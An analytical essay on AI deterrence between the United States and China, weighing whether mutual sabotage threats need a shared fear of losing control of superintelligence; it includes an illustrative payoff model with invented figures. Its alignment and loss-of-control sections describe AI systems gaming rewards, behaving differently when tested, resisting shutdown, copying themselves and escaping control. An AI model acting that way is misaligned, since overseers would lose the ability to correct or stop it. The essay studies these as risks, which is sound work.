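# Shared fear of losing control as a foundation for AI deterrence

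## Deterrence, superintelligence and the two fears

AI deterrence is the idea that states can keep one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed the best-known form of AI deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.

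The proposal applies chiefly to the United States and China, which lead the world in AI development and both have nuclear weapons. Much of the debate about it is about practical questions, such as whether one side could detect the other's project in time. Another dispute is about what the two governments would have to believe about superintelligence for such threats to deter them. In particular, it is disputed whether both would have to fear that superintelligence would escape everyone's control, including its builder's.

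### What deterrence means

Deterring a state means discouraging it from doing something it might want to do, while compelling it means making it do something it does not want to do. *What Deters and Why* (2018), a RAND Corporation study of how the United States can prevent attacks on distant allies, takes its broadest definition of deterrence from Alexander George and Richard Smoke, who define it as persuading an opponent that the costs or risks of an action outweigh its benefits. A threat therefore depends on what the other government expects to happen. Even a strong state's threat fails if the rival's leaders overlook it, disbelieve it or find reasons to dismiss it. The RAND study cites Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 as a leading case of a government ignoring strong evidence of the risks.

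Governments also weigh an action against the alternatives they see, so a threat that would stop a contented state may not stop one that fears the alternatives more than the threat. In 1979, according to *What Deters and Why*, Soviet leaders worried so much about losing a client state in Afghanistan that they played down the dangers of invading it. A government that thinks its rival is about to win a contest for superintelligence could think the same way.

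Nuclear deterrence between Washington and Moscow rested on retaliation. Neither side could gain by striking first, because the other could survive a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker, which strategists call mutual assured destruction. Deterrence can also rest on prevention, where one state threatens to wreck a rival's effort before it succeeds. The rival then expects to fail and has less reason to begin.

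Deterrence by punishment threatens costs that the aggressor will suffer even if its action succeeds, while deterrence by denial convinces the aggressor that the action will fail. Some theorists consider denial more persuasive, since a government can see troops on a border but has to guess whether its opponent would carry out a punishment. Preventive sabotage does not fit neatly into either type. Its purpose is denial, but it depends on a rival deciding at the time to act, at some risk to itself. The builder therefore has to guess at the rival's resolve, as it would with a threat of punishment, and that guess depends on what the builder thinks the rival fears.

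### Superintelligence and the control problem

Superintelligence has no agreed definition. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use the least controversial definition they can find, which is a system that greatly outperforms people in virtually all economically relevant domains. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that the gap between such a system and a human could be as wide as the gap between humans and frogs.

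The route that worries strategists most is an intelligence recursion, in which fully autonomous AI systems research and build their successors with little human oversight. Today, AI systems do much of the research work, but people still direct it. In a recursion, each generation would be better at designing the next, and the leading project could quickly pull away from its competitors.

The alignment problem is how to make an AI system, including a superintelligence, reliably pursue what its developers intend. Rendall and colleagues explain why this is hard. Developers train their systems partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards behaviour they approve of. The reward is only a stand-in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Some have knowingly broken rules that their developers set. Training also selects for good behaviour without revealing much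 about the goals behind it. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training but very different behaviour afterwards. Testing is an imperfect check, because the most advanced systems can frequently tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

Loss of control is the extreme result, in which an AI system acts on its own goals and no human, including its builder, can correct or stop it. A superintelligent system would have a strong incentive to keep people from switching it off, because it could achieve almost any goal better if it kept running. It could copy itself elsewhere or persuade people to leave it on. Even without being hostile, it could do terrible harm as a side effect of taking resources that people depend on. From here on, "ruin" means the outcome in which humans lose control and all states suffer, including the one that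 built the system.

The likelihood of ruin remains unsettled. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question, gave disasters of this order at least a 10 per cent chance. These are expert opinions about something nobody has observed, and a government can take them as grounds for alarm or ignore them.

A superintelligence that stayed under control would raise a different danger. It could give whoever controlled it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that rivals could no longer resist militarily. The standard definition, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in 2014, sets the bar at complete world domination (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). A state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers might design new weapons much faster than anyone else. It might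 even neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent by locating the rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building an impenetrable missile defence.

Some scholars doubt this. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods, even against a superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that the advantage would require a lead of many steps, which a competitor could cut short by stealing the leader's model. But deterrence depends more on what governments believe than on who is right, and a state that waits for proof of a rival's decisive advantage will be too late to prevent it.

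### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Under MAIM, each capable state threatens to disable a rival's AI project if the rival makes a bid for sole control of superintelligence. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME essay that presents the proposal to general readers, describes scenarios in which the United States threatens a Chinese project and Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin threatens an American one. The means range from covert sabotage and cyberattacks to, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. Projects are currently vulnerable to all of these because their data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile.

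The threat should apply to the intelligence recursion. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later defence of the proposal, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that disruption would clearly be warranted if a rival had a huge fleet of AI systems engineering the next generation on their own. They reject a threshold like "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches competent people in all areas) as too vague to guide anyone. They single out recursion because it is the most likely way for one state to get too far ahead for others to catch up, and because human oversight would be weakest then. They add that most projections put the time from the start of a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave rivals time to act.

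Hendrycks and Khoja call sabotaging a rival's superintelligence project preemption and compare it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. Scholars of war often use that word more narrowly, for a strike to head off an imminent attack, and call it prevention when a state acts against a capability its rival does not yet have. By that usage MAIM is a preventive regime, because an unfinished superintelligence project does not yet threaten anyone and a government that sabotages one is acting on a forecast.

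MAIM's proponents present it first as a description of how things already stand. They think no great power would let a rival acquire the means to overwhelm it, whatever the rival promised. In Hendrycks and Khoja's example, an American pledge to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands already routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. Any state that approaches superintelligence should therefore expect interference, with or without a treaty. The proponents also recommend that states say which activities would provoke them, agree on graduated steps of escalation, and develop ways to verify what the other side is doing, so that a rival can foresee the response and avoid it. They hope to hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to a more stable arrangement.

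The claim that all this is already the default is the weakest part. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers who have never seen a superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. They also grant that Washington risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and that an evident intelligence explosion on the other side could change minds. Even if states are ready to sabotage a rival's project, an unspoken readiness does not deter a builder who doesn't expect it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that the key players "have to already believe in MAIM for MAIM to work". They add that a builder will expect sabotage mostly if it believes that its adversaries see AI development beyond some point either as extremely dangerous or as the way to a decisive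 strategic advantage.

### Two reasons to want a project stopped

Writers on AI deterrence often mention two fears together. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay that calls MAIM probably the most widely discussed proposal of its kind, says that a great power may fear subjugation by a rival that has superintelligence, or may fear that superintelligence "once unleashed" will threaten humanity. Either fear could lead a government to support a regime of mutual sabotage, but the two have different implications for the government's own AI project.

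Fear of dominance is the fear that a rival will build superintelligence, keep control of it and use it against everyone else. A state with only this fear wants the rival stopped, but would be glad to build superintelligence first itself. Fear of losing control is the fear that the system will not work as intended, in which case it hardly matters which state built it. Roussel and colleagues call the damage from an uncontrolled superintelligence a "public cost", since it falls on developer and rival alike. In their account, losing a race to a rival who stays in control is different, because the loser forgoes supremacy but survives, and may even share in some of the benefits.

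| Fear | What goes wrong | Who suffers | Whose project the state wants to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's dominance | The rival builds superintelligence and controls it | The states that the rival can then dominate | The rival's only |
| Loss of control | Someone builds superintelligence and nobody controls it | Every state, the builder included | The rival's and its own |

A single project cannot end in both a decisive strategic advantage and a loss of control because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe, the advantage requires that somebody rem ​ain in charge of the AI systems that provide it. But nobody knows beforehand which outcome is coming, so a government can fear both, and the case for MAIM appeals to both fears. The difference between them is clearest among allies. An ally of the United States has comparatively little reason to fear American dominance, yet Hendrycks and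 Khoja think even allies would be gravely concerned if a state began a recursion, because a loss of control would threaten them too.

The last column of the table makes no practical difference to a country with little chance of building superintelligence, such as Russia, because it has no project of its own to give up and either fear would give it reason to stop other people's projects. The distinction matters for states that could win the race, currently the United States and China.

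The second row also rests on the assumption that a state thinks its own project is about as likely to escape control as its rival's. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race partly for safety, because a comfortable lead could give it time for alignment work. A government that accepts this argument may be very afraid of losing control and still want to stop only its rival's project. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the plan would work, because it depends on China not attacking first and on Washington actually using its lead to work on safety.

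Researchers still disagree about how much each fear can restrain the two governments. On one view, threats of sabotage will deter them only if both believe that an uncontrolled superintelligence would ruin everyone, including its builder. Hendrycks and Khoja rest their case mainly on the fear of a rival's dominance, which they think is enough to sustain the threats without any shared fear of losing control. Roussel and colleagues argue that if states consider losing control bad enough, each will hold back out of self-interest, without being threatened. Others expect both states to race whatever they fear, because each would rather take the shared risk than let the other build superintelligence first.

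## The case that deterrence needs a shared fear of losing control

To say that deterrence needs a shared fear of losing control is to say more than that such fear would help. It means that threats of sabotage will fail between two governments that worry only about each other's dominance. Writers on AI deterrence supply the parts of this argument, though none of those discussed here draws the full conclusion. At its strongest, it runs like this:

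1. A state that thinks it could lose control of superintelligence expects to gain less from racing, so a weaker threat is enough to stop it.
2. A state that fears ruin has more reason to carry out a threat of sabotage, and its rival has more reason to believe the threat.
3. A threatened state that shares the fear can accept a halt as being in its own interest, instead of as a surrender.
4. Even the builder's allies have a reason to object, because ruin would reach them too.
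5. Without the fear, the builder expects a great prize, doubts that its rival will act, regards a halt as defeat and can count on its friends. No threat that a state could safely make would outweigh all that.
6. The United States and China are each a possible builder and a possible saboteur, so deterrence between them holds only if both fear losing control.

Most of these steps describe how fear would help deterrence, but the conclusion depends on the claim that threats fail without that fear, which is much harder to establish.

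### How fear would support a threat

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, lists conditions for deterrence to work. The builder must be unable to reach its goal without crossing a red line, and the deterring state must be able to monitor that line and explain it clearly. The deterring state also needs the means and the will to act. The harm it threatens must exceed what the builder hopes to gain, and the builder must respond to incentives. A shared fear of losing control could strengthen the deterring state's will and reduce the gain the builder expects. It would not help the state find a hidden project or make a cyberattack more effective.

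In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) writes that an international agreement to restrain AI could break down if leaders refuse to commit to enforcing it, since enforcement could in extreme cases mean military force. But Barnett thinks leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to enforce the limits on others.

The inference is plausible, but Barnett offers it as a judgement, without evidence, and is considering a negotiated agreement with inspections rather than a standoff. It could also fail even if a government is sincere, because one cautious enough to give up superintelligence may be too cautious to strike a nuclear-armed rival's data centres.

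Fear of losing control could also change how a builder sees the demand to stop. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence. Two rival governments are unlikely to settle that argument, but if both thought the project might ruin them, the builder could stop without conceding it.

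Rendall and colleagues point out that no state benefits when a rival loses control of superintelligence. They compare the situation with nuclear safety in the Cold War, which offers some precedent for rivals recognising a shared interest. The United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This was a much smaller concession than giving up superintelligence would be.

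A halt would also require a government to restrain its own companies. MIRI suggests that governments may let their firms continue because they fear that any interference would spoil their chance of winning. A government that feared ruin would have a reason to step in.

Allies' objections would matter most if they controlled something the builder needed. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and according to Barnett, only a handful of suppliers make the specialised memory and lithography machines that chip production requires. Several of those suppliers are in countries friendly to the United States. An ally that trusted Washington not to dominate it would have little reason to withhold supplies from an American project, but it would have a strong reason if it expected the project to escape control. This pressure would mainly constrain the United States, because China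 depends less on allies' goodwill.

### What MAIM's proponents and critics say about belief

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats loss of control as a danger to every state. It discusses three ways this could happen: human control could erode gradually, people could let AI agents loose, or developers could fail to contain an intelligence recursion. The paper warns that a state trying to monopolise advanced AI should expect rivals to sabotage the attempt, partly because the state might lose control of the AI.

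The paper is less confident that the danger would restrain the builder. It cites the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warns that officials could similarly "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were falling behind. It compares several powers taking that gamble to global Russian roulette. The officials in this passage know about the risk and race anyway, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which deterrence depends on shared fear. The paper also does not make such fear a condition of MAIM.

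Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum come closer to stating a condition. They say a builder will expect sabotage mostly if it thinks its adversaries see advanced AI either as extremely dangerous or as the way to a decisive strategic advantage. A rival that fears only domination therefore satisfies the condition, and the builder need not fear anything except the rival's reaction. "Extremely dangerous" is also broader than loss of control, because their list of catastrophic risks includes deliberate misuse of AI that works as intended. Under their condition, the builder must recognise a rival's alarm, but the two governments need not fear the same thing.

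Other descriptions of deterrence also allow it to rest on fear of a rival's dominance alone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that the threat of either a rival's strategic advantage or a rival's misaligned AI could motivate sabotage. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* derives the logic of MAIM only from the prospect of a rival's dominance, without mentioning loss of control.

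That reasoning depends on the belief that superintelligence would bring dominance. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubts that the leading state would be far enough ahead of the others for superintelligence to give it control of the world. A government that shared this doubt would have little reason to risk war over a rival's project unless it also feared that the project would escape control. Fear of ruin would then be its only motive. But Wildeford also warns that countries may not see AI advances as threats severe enough to justify military action, and a government that took this view would not be moved to act by fear of either dominance or ruin.

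### An illustration with invented figures

A simple calculation shows how much difference the fear could make. All the figures are invented. A government must choose between racing to superintelligence and holding back, and it compares every outcome with a safe win, in which it builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it. The quantities are:

- V = 1, the value of a safe win;
- q, the chance of ruin if the government completes its project;
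- C, the cost of ruin, on the same scale as V;
- m, the chance that the rival sabotages the project and stops it;
- k = 0.2, what the builder loses if that happens;
- b = 0.3, the value of holding back.

If nobody stops the project, the government wins safely with probability 1 − q and suffers ruin with probability q, so on average it can expect (1 − q)V − qC. It gets that far only with probability 1 − m. Otherwise it loses k. The threat deters the government when racing is worth less than holding back:

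(1 − m)[(1 − q)V − qC] − mk < b

Writing G for the value of a race that nobody stops, (1 − q)V − qC, and solving for m gives the chance of sabotage that the threat has to reach:

m > (G − b) / (G + k)

Suppose first that the government sees no risk of losing control, so q = 0 and G = 1. It will then race unless it thinks the probability that its rival will stop it, m, is greater than 0.7 / 1.2, or about 58 per cent.

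Suppose the government now puts the chance of ruin at 15 per cent, the same risk that Roussel and colleagues assign to a racing state in their model. If ruin would be three times as bad as a safe win would be good, then C = 3 and G falls to 0.85 − 0.45 = 0.40. The required chance of sabotage is 0.10 / 0.60, or about 17 per cent. If C = 4, G is only 0.25, which is less than the 0.30 the government gets by holding back, so it holds back even if nobody threatens it.

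| Chance and cost of ruin | Value of a race nobody stops (G) | Chance of sabotage needed | Position it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | 1.00 | More than 58% | Fear of a rival's dominance is enough |
| q = 15%, C = 3 | 0.40 | About 17% | Deterrence needs a shared fear of losing control |
| q = 15%, C = 4 | 0.25 | None | Shared fear restrains states without threats |

Hendrycks and Khoja's case resembles the top row, because it relies on threats that would have to work even against a builder confident of keeping control. Roussel and colleagues' case is the bottom row, in which the government holds back because of its own calculation. The argument for a shared fear belongs between these two rows, where racing looks only slightly better than holding back and a modest threat is enough to reverse the choice.

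This middle ground is fairly narrow. With q at 15 per cent, the threat must reach 44 per cent if ruin is as bad as a safe win is good, and 33 per cent if it is twice as bad. Once C passes about 3.7, no threat is needed. A government that becomes more confident of keeping control moves back towards the top row, and one that values winning more needs a stronger threat to deter it.

The table has no row for the view that states will race whatever they fear, because that view rejects an assumption behind all three rows. The value of 0.3 for holding back assumes that the rival holds back too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the race with a nuclear standoff, in which waiting preserves the peace and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In an AI race, the paper argues, a state that waits does not reduce the chance of global catastrophe,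 so a worse catastrophe gives it no more reason to wait. In the illustration, the state then faces the same loss from ruin whether it races or holds back, so that loss does not affect the comparison.

A defender of deterrence can answer that if each government can stop the other's project, neither has to assume that its rival will go ahead, so holding back is still worthwhile. The fear of ruin therefore reduces the incentive to race only where something also restrains the rival, such as the threat of sabotage or the rival's own fear.

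### The saboteur's side

So far the chance of sabotage, m, has been a given. In practice it depends on how much the other government stands to lose if it lets the builder finish. Let L = 1 be the loss from being dominated. If the builder completes its project, the other government is dominated with probability 1 − q and shares in the ruin with probability q, so its expected loss is:

(1 − q)L + qC

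This is 1 when q = 0, and 0.85 + 0.45 = 1.3 when q is 15 per cent and C = 3. So the fear that makes the builder less eager to race also gives its rival 30 per cent more reason to stop the builder.

How much the fear of ruin matters depends on how much sabotage would harm the saboteur, including through the risk of war. If sabotage is certain to work and the harm is below 1, fear of dominance is enough to make the government act. If the harm is above 1.3, the government will not act even with both fears. Fear of ruin changes the decision only when the harm lies between those figures. It matters more for the builder, because it makes a race that nobody stops worth 60 per cent less.

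The increase also depends on the government considering ruin worse than domination. The formula can be rewritten as L + q(C − L), so if the government considers the two equally bad, the fear of ruin adds nothing to its stake. A government that prefers ruin to domination has less reason to sabotage a project that might escape control than one that is certain to succeed.

### Whether the fear is necessary

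The illustration supports the claim that fear of ruin makes deterrence easier. In it, a government that sees no risk of ruin will still hold back if it thinks the chance of sabotage is above 58 per cent. Raising the value of holding back from 0.3 to 0.8, perhaps by promising the builder a share in the benefits of a later joint project, would also lower that threshold to 17 per cent with q still at zero. So would raising the loss from being sabotaged from 0.2 to 3.2.

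The claim that fear of losing control lets a state accept a halt has a similar weakness, because fear of domination can do the same. Rehman and colleagues object, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state which halts its AI development loses essentially what it would lose to sabotage. If so, it may as well continue development and risk being sabotaged. In the illustration, this means that holding back is worth −0.2, the same as being sabotaged. No chance of sabotage short of certainty would then deter the government in either of the upper two rows of the table. But a halt on both sides can be better than being sabotaged for a government that fears ruin, because it prevents a catastrophe, and also for one that fears only domination, because it stops the rival.

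The claim that deterrence needs a shared fear of losing control is more convincing when it rests on the practical limits of sabotage. MIRI doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a determined state. If a training run is corrupted, its developers can return to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have hit. In two tabletop exercises that simulate a race to superintelligence, the American and Chinese sides have commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both have continued more slowly. MIRI acknowledges that this is a limited sample. Players also do not face the real consequences of striking or holding back.

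If MIRI is right, a builder might put the chance of being stopped for good well below 58 per cent but above 17 per cent. At 30 per cent, racing is worth 0.64 to a builder with no fear of ruin, more than twice the value of holding back. With q at 15 per cent and C = 3, racing is worth only 0.22, so the builder holds back. To deter the fearless builder, the rival would have to threaten something much worse than the loss of the project. MIRI expects this would mean attacks on targets unrelated to AI, or general hostilities, with a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

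That is a serious reason to want both sides to fear losing control, but it depends on the present limits of sabotage and on how leaders weigh risks. The calculation assumes that a government chooses whatever has the best average outcome. MIRI notes that governments are often more cautious than that, and that a high enough chance of losing a huge investment might stop one from racing even when racing has the better average outcome. It adds that the prospect of total victory or defeat could also push leaders to take risks they would normally refuse.

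The two fears are also harder to separate than the illustration suggests. As Rendall and colleagues observe, leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction will underestimate the risk of losing control, but they will also be less inclined to start a preventive war. Leaders who fear domination by a superintelligence believe it could defeat a nuclear-armed great power, so they have reason to think it could also defeat its own builder if it escaped control. A government could fear a rival's superintelligence and still put the chance of ruin at zero only if it were confident that the builder could keep the system under control.

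## The case that fear of a rival's dominance is enough

A government with no opinion about alignment can still fear a rival's superintelligence project, because a rival that keeps control of the system may be able to dictate terms to everyone else. On the view that this fear is enough for deterrence, states will threaten sabotage whatever they believe about the control problem, and a builder will hold back because it expects those threats.

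In their TIME essay, printed as *A Cold War Model for AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt (2025) imagine China reaching the verge of superintelligence before the United States. They write that this would pose an existential threat to American security "regardless of whether Beijing could maintain control over what it was building", which could make it rational to threaten sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue similarly in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival keeps control of it.

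Hendrycks and Khoja argue that dominance alone would provoke a strong reaction because a state with sole access to superintelligence could probably dominate its rivals completely, whereas many other military disadvantages are bearable. This argument doesn't depend on the builder's own views on control. A builder certain that its system would obey would face the same threats, because its rivals fear being dominated by a superintelligence that obeys the builder.

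*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, adds that a misaligned American superintelligence would be no better for China than an obedient one. The system could take power from both countries, so China would lose its independence either way. If Beijing considered the two outcomes equally bad, its reason for sabotage would be just as strong however likely it thought a loss of control was.

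That supports the case as it applies to the saboteur, who seems to need no particular belief about alignment. But it doesn't show that fear of dominance is enough by itself, because Delaney includes a takeover by the AI among China's reasons to expect the worst.

### Delaney's estimate

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reduces the argument for MAIM to three premises and estimates how likely each is to be true. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads and China carries out the sabotage.

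1. China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent). By this he means that the Communist Party loses power or that China stops being a great power.
2. If China expects this, it will sabotage American AI development badly enough to delay it by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
3. If China does so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

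Multiplying the probabilities of the three premises gives about 25 per cent, which Delaney presents as the chance that this dynamic will slow AI development by at least six months. But by his own definitions, a delay of that length requires only the first two premises, which have a combined probability of 42 per cent. The 25 per cent is better read as the chance that China's sabotage works and the United States then gives way.

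Even if China were certain to expect disempowerment, Delaney's estimate would rise only to 36 per cent, because he also doubts that China would act and that Washington would yield. He thinks China might fear retaliation or expect to catch up quickly. Washington might mistake Chinese threats for a bluff, since many of Beijing's past "final warnings" came to nothing, or might refuse to look weak. But he also thinks the American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about supremacy, and that a settlement in which both countries survive as major powers would meet most American objectives.

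These figures mainly describe attacks that take place, but deterrence succeeds when no attack is needed. Delaney notes that if Washington thought China was very likely to attack and the US was very likely to back down, its best strategy might be not to race, or at least not to race visibly.

The credences are one person's judgement, and readers who replied to Delaney's original post disagreed with the first of them. One put it at about 90 per cent, arguing that China's habit of seeking strategic parity would be motive enough for sabotage, even without a belief in decisive advantage. Another thought 70 per cent was much too high, partly because Chinese technology executives could always assure the leadership that they were only slightly behind.

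### Whether anyone could gain a decisive lead

Fear of dominance depends on the belief that one state could get far enough ahead to dominate. Wildeford and Delaney give several reasons to doubt this. AI capabilities may keep advancing without a sudden jump, as they did between 2022 and 2025, when China stayed about six months behind. China could also steal the leading model. Even a state that fell behind could probably protect its nuclear forces well enough to retaliate.

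Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider what would happen if the United States lost the race but its nuclear forces survived. It could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it would be much less able to project power abroad and could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. That would be a serious loss, though a government might well prefer it to starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival.

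James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. An attacker could not realistically test a disarming first strike, and the defender could use decoys, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's gap of a few months is a poor guide to what would happen in an intelligence recursion, when the leader could expand its research effort enormously and leap ahead. In a comment beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of the paper argues that the gap in capabilities matters most, and that a small gap in time can become a large gap in capabilities if progress accelerates. The commenter concedes that rivals would have less incentive for sabotage if they confidently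 expected the gap to stay small.

Even if Fearon is right about the weapons, a mistaken fear of dominance could still drive states to act. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, even if they are wrong. A government might attack because it feared a disarming strike that was technically impossible. Rendall and colleagues also warn that unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

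If progress is gradual, states might never come to believe that a rival is about to dominate. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps and at different speeds in different fields, with no single moment at which anyone could gain absolute hegemony. He also expects a series of dangerous incidents along the way, some involving AI systems that slip out of control. If he is right, the fear of dominance may never become acute, while actual incidents would reinforce the fear of losing control.

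Even a strong fear of dominance does not have to lead to sabotage. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a nuclear power worried about its arsenal might spread the authority to launch among more people, or build a "dead hand" system that fires automatically. Either step would raise the risk of accidental war without stopping the rival's AI project.

### Whether governments would see the danger in time

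Wildeford and Delaney doubt that governments will recognise what is at stake. Leaders would have to be very confident that AI was about to bring dominance, while most people see training an AI system as normal business and bombing a data centre as outrageous.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little excuse for the spying and preparation they already do. They say that many American security analysts understand the argument about superintelligence, and that we should assume Chinese analysts do too. They expect norms to follow, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

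This is a good answer for espionage and minor cyberattacks, which agencies could carry out without their leaders believing anything unusual. It is less convincing for missile strikes, because a president or general secretary would have to order them and might not be convinced of what their analysts understand.

Hendrycks and Khoja attribute the same doubt about foresight to David Abecassis, who wrote *Refining MAIM* for MIRI. His essay focuses more on detection. A recursion might move too quickly for even an alert government to identify and stop. AI developers struggle to predict what their own next model will be able to do, and they can add capabilities after training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance. A builder could also advance in small steps, none of which looked serious enough to justify an attack.

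*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could demand inspections by threatening sabotage, which would make detection easier. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state that cannot yet tell whether its rival has crossed the line cannot make that threat credibly. It would have to threaten something else, such as targets unrelated to dangerous AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive is enough, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice a nationwide blackout, whereas a recursion might go on inside a company's data centres for weeks before a rival understood it. The example shows that a vague threshold can deter when crossing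 it is obvious, but Abecassis describes a situation where it isn't.

### Whether the threat would stop the builder

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise the objection that halting leaves a state about as badly off as sabotage does, so the threat of sabotage gives it no reason to stop.

Hendrycks and Khoja do not dispute the comparison of costs, but they argue that the threats would be useful even against a state determined to race. If rivals tied their threats to an intelligence recursion, that state might choose a less dangerous method of development. Protecting its data centres would use up money and effort that it could have spent on research, and doing so despite repeated warnings would confirm its hostile intentions. They also doubt that any state facing such a response would continue whatever the consequences.

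Most of this reply is about slowing the builder down and learning what it intends. That might be worth doing, but deterrence requires the builder to stop. A better answer is that a mutual halt, unlike sabotage, also ends the rival project the builder feared.

Abecassis argues that the more power superintelligence would confer, the more a rival stands to lose if the builder finishes, but the more the builder stands to gain. In the illustration with invented figures, a builder with no fear of ruin held back only if it put the chance of sabotage above 58 per cent. If a safe win were worth three times as much and nothing else changed, that threshold would rise to 84 per cent. Believing that superintelligence brings dominance therefore makes the rival more willing to sabotage and the builder harder to deter. Fear of losing control does not make the builder harder to deter, because it makes finishing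 less attractive.

The builder can make threats too. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which raised the possibility of nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. Mazarr thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent it, which gives a frightened builder a reason to hurry.

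### What each fear produces

A government can express fear of a rival's dominance and fear of losing control of AI at the same time. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, notes that China's state security minister warned about the risks of American AI in the same days as the country's internet regulator warned about models escaping their test environments. The two fears still restrain states in different ways.

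| | Fear of a rival's dominance | Fear of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it restrains | The rival, through threats | The state that has the fear, and the rival through threats |
| Whether a halt can be mutual | Yes, as a bargain that both sides verify | Yes, and each side has less to gain by cheating |
| Whether a promise of good conduct removes it | In principle, but the promise is hard to believe | No, because a sincere builder can still lose control |
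| The leading state's own reason to stop | None, apart from the risk of sabotage and war | Its own survival |

Fear of a rival's dominance gives a state more reason to speed up its own project. In Wildeford and Delaney's summary of the case for MAIM, China would be inclined to race while also threatening the American project if it expected superintelligence to bring world domination. All restraint is then external, and it can fail dangerously. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

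Even so, the two sides could agree to halt together from fear of dominance alone. Delaney argues that the United States would probably escalate if China attacked American projects while continuing with its own. A China worried enough to attack would therefore probably accept limits on itself in return for an American slowdown. Each side would give up its chance of winning to remove the risk of losing, which is reasonable only if the other side keeps to the agreement. A government that secretly broke it could gain dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that wary rivals would be unlikely to agree to a voluntary halt without a robust way to detect and stop violations. Fear of losing control makes cheating less tempting, since the cheater would face the same danger, but a government that doubted its rival had this fear would still want inspections.

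The two fears differ most in how well promises could calm them. A builder could try to calm a rival's fear of dominance by promising not to abuse its lead. But Delaney finds it hard to imagine any promise that would still bind the United States once it had a decisive strategic advantage, since nobody could then put pressure on it. He points out that even then, conquering China might not be worthwhile. But he adds in a note to the original post that Washington might still want to weaken China before it could catch up and become a threat.

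One possible solution is to build the promise into the AI by designing it to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to replace it with a version that would. A rival would then have to trust the builder's alignment work as well as its intentions. If the rival instead fears that the builder will lose control of the AI, the builder's intentions are irrelevant, and only evidence that the system would stay under control could help.

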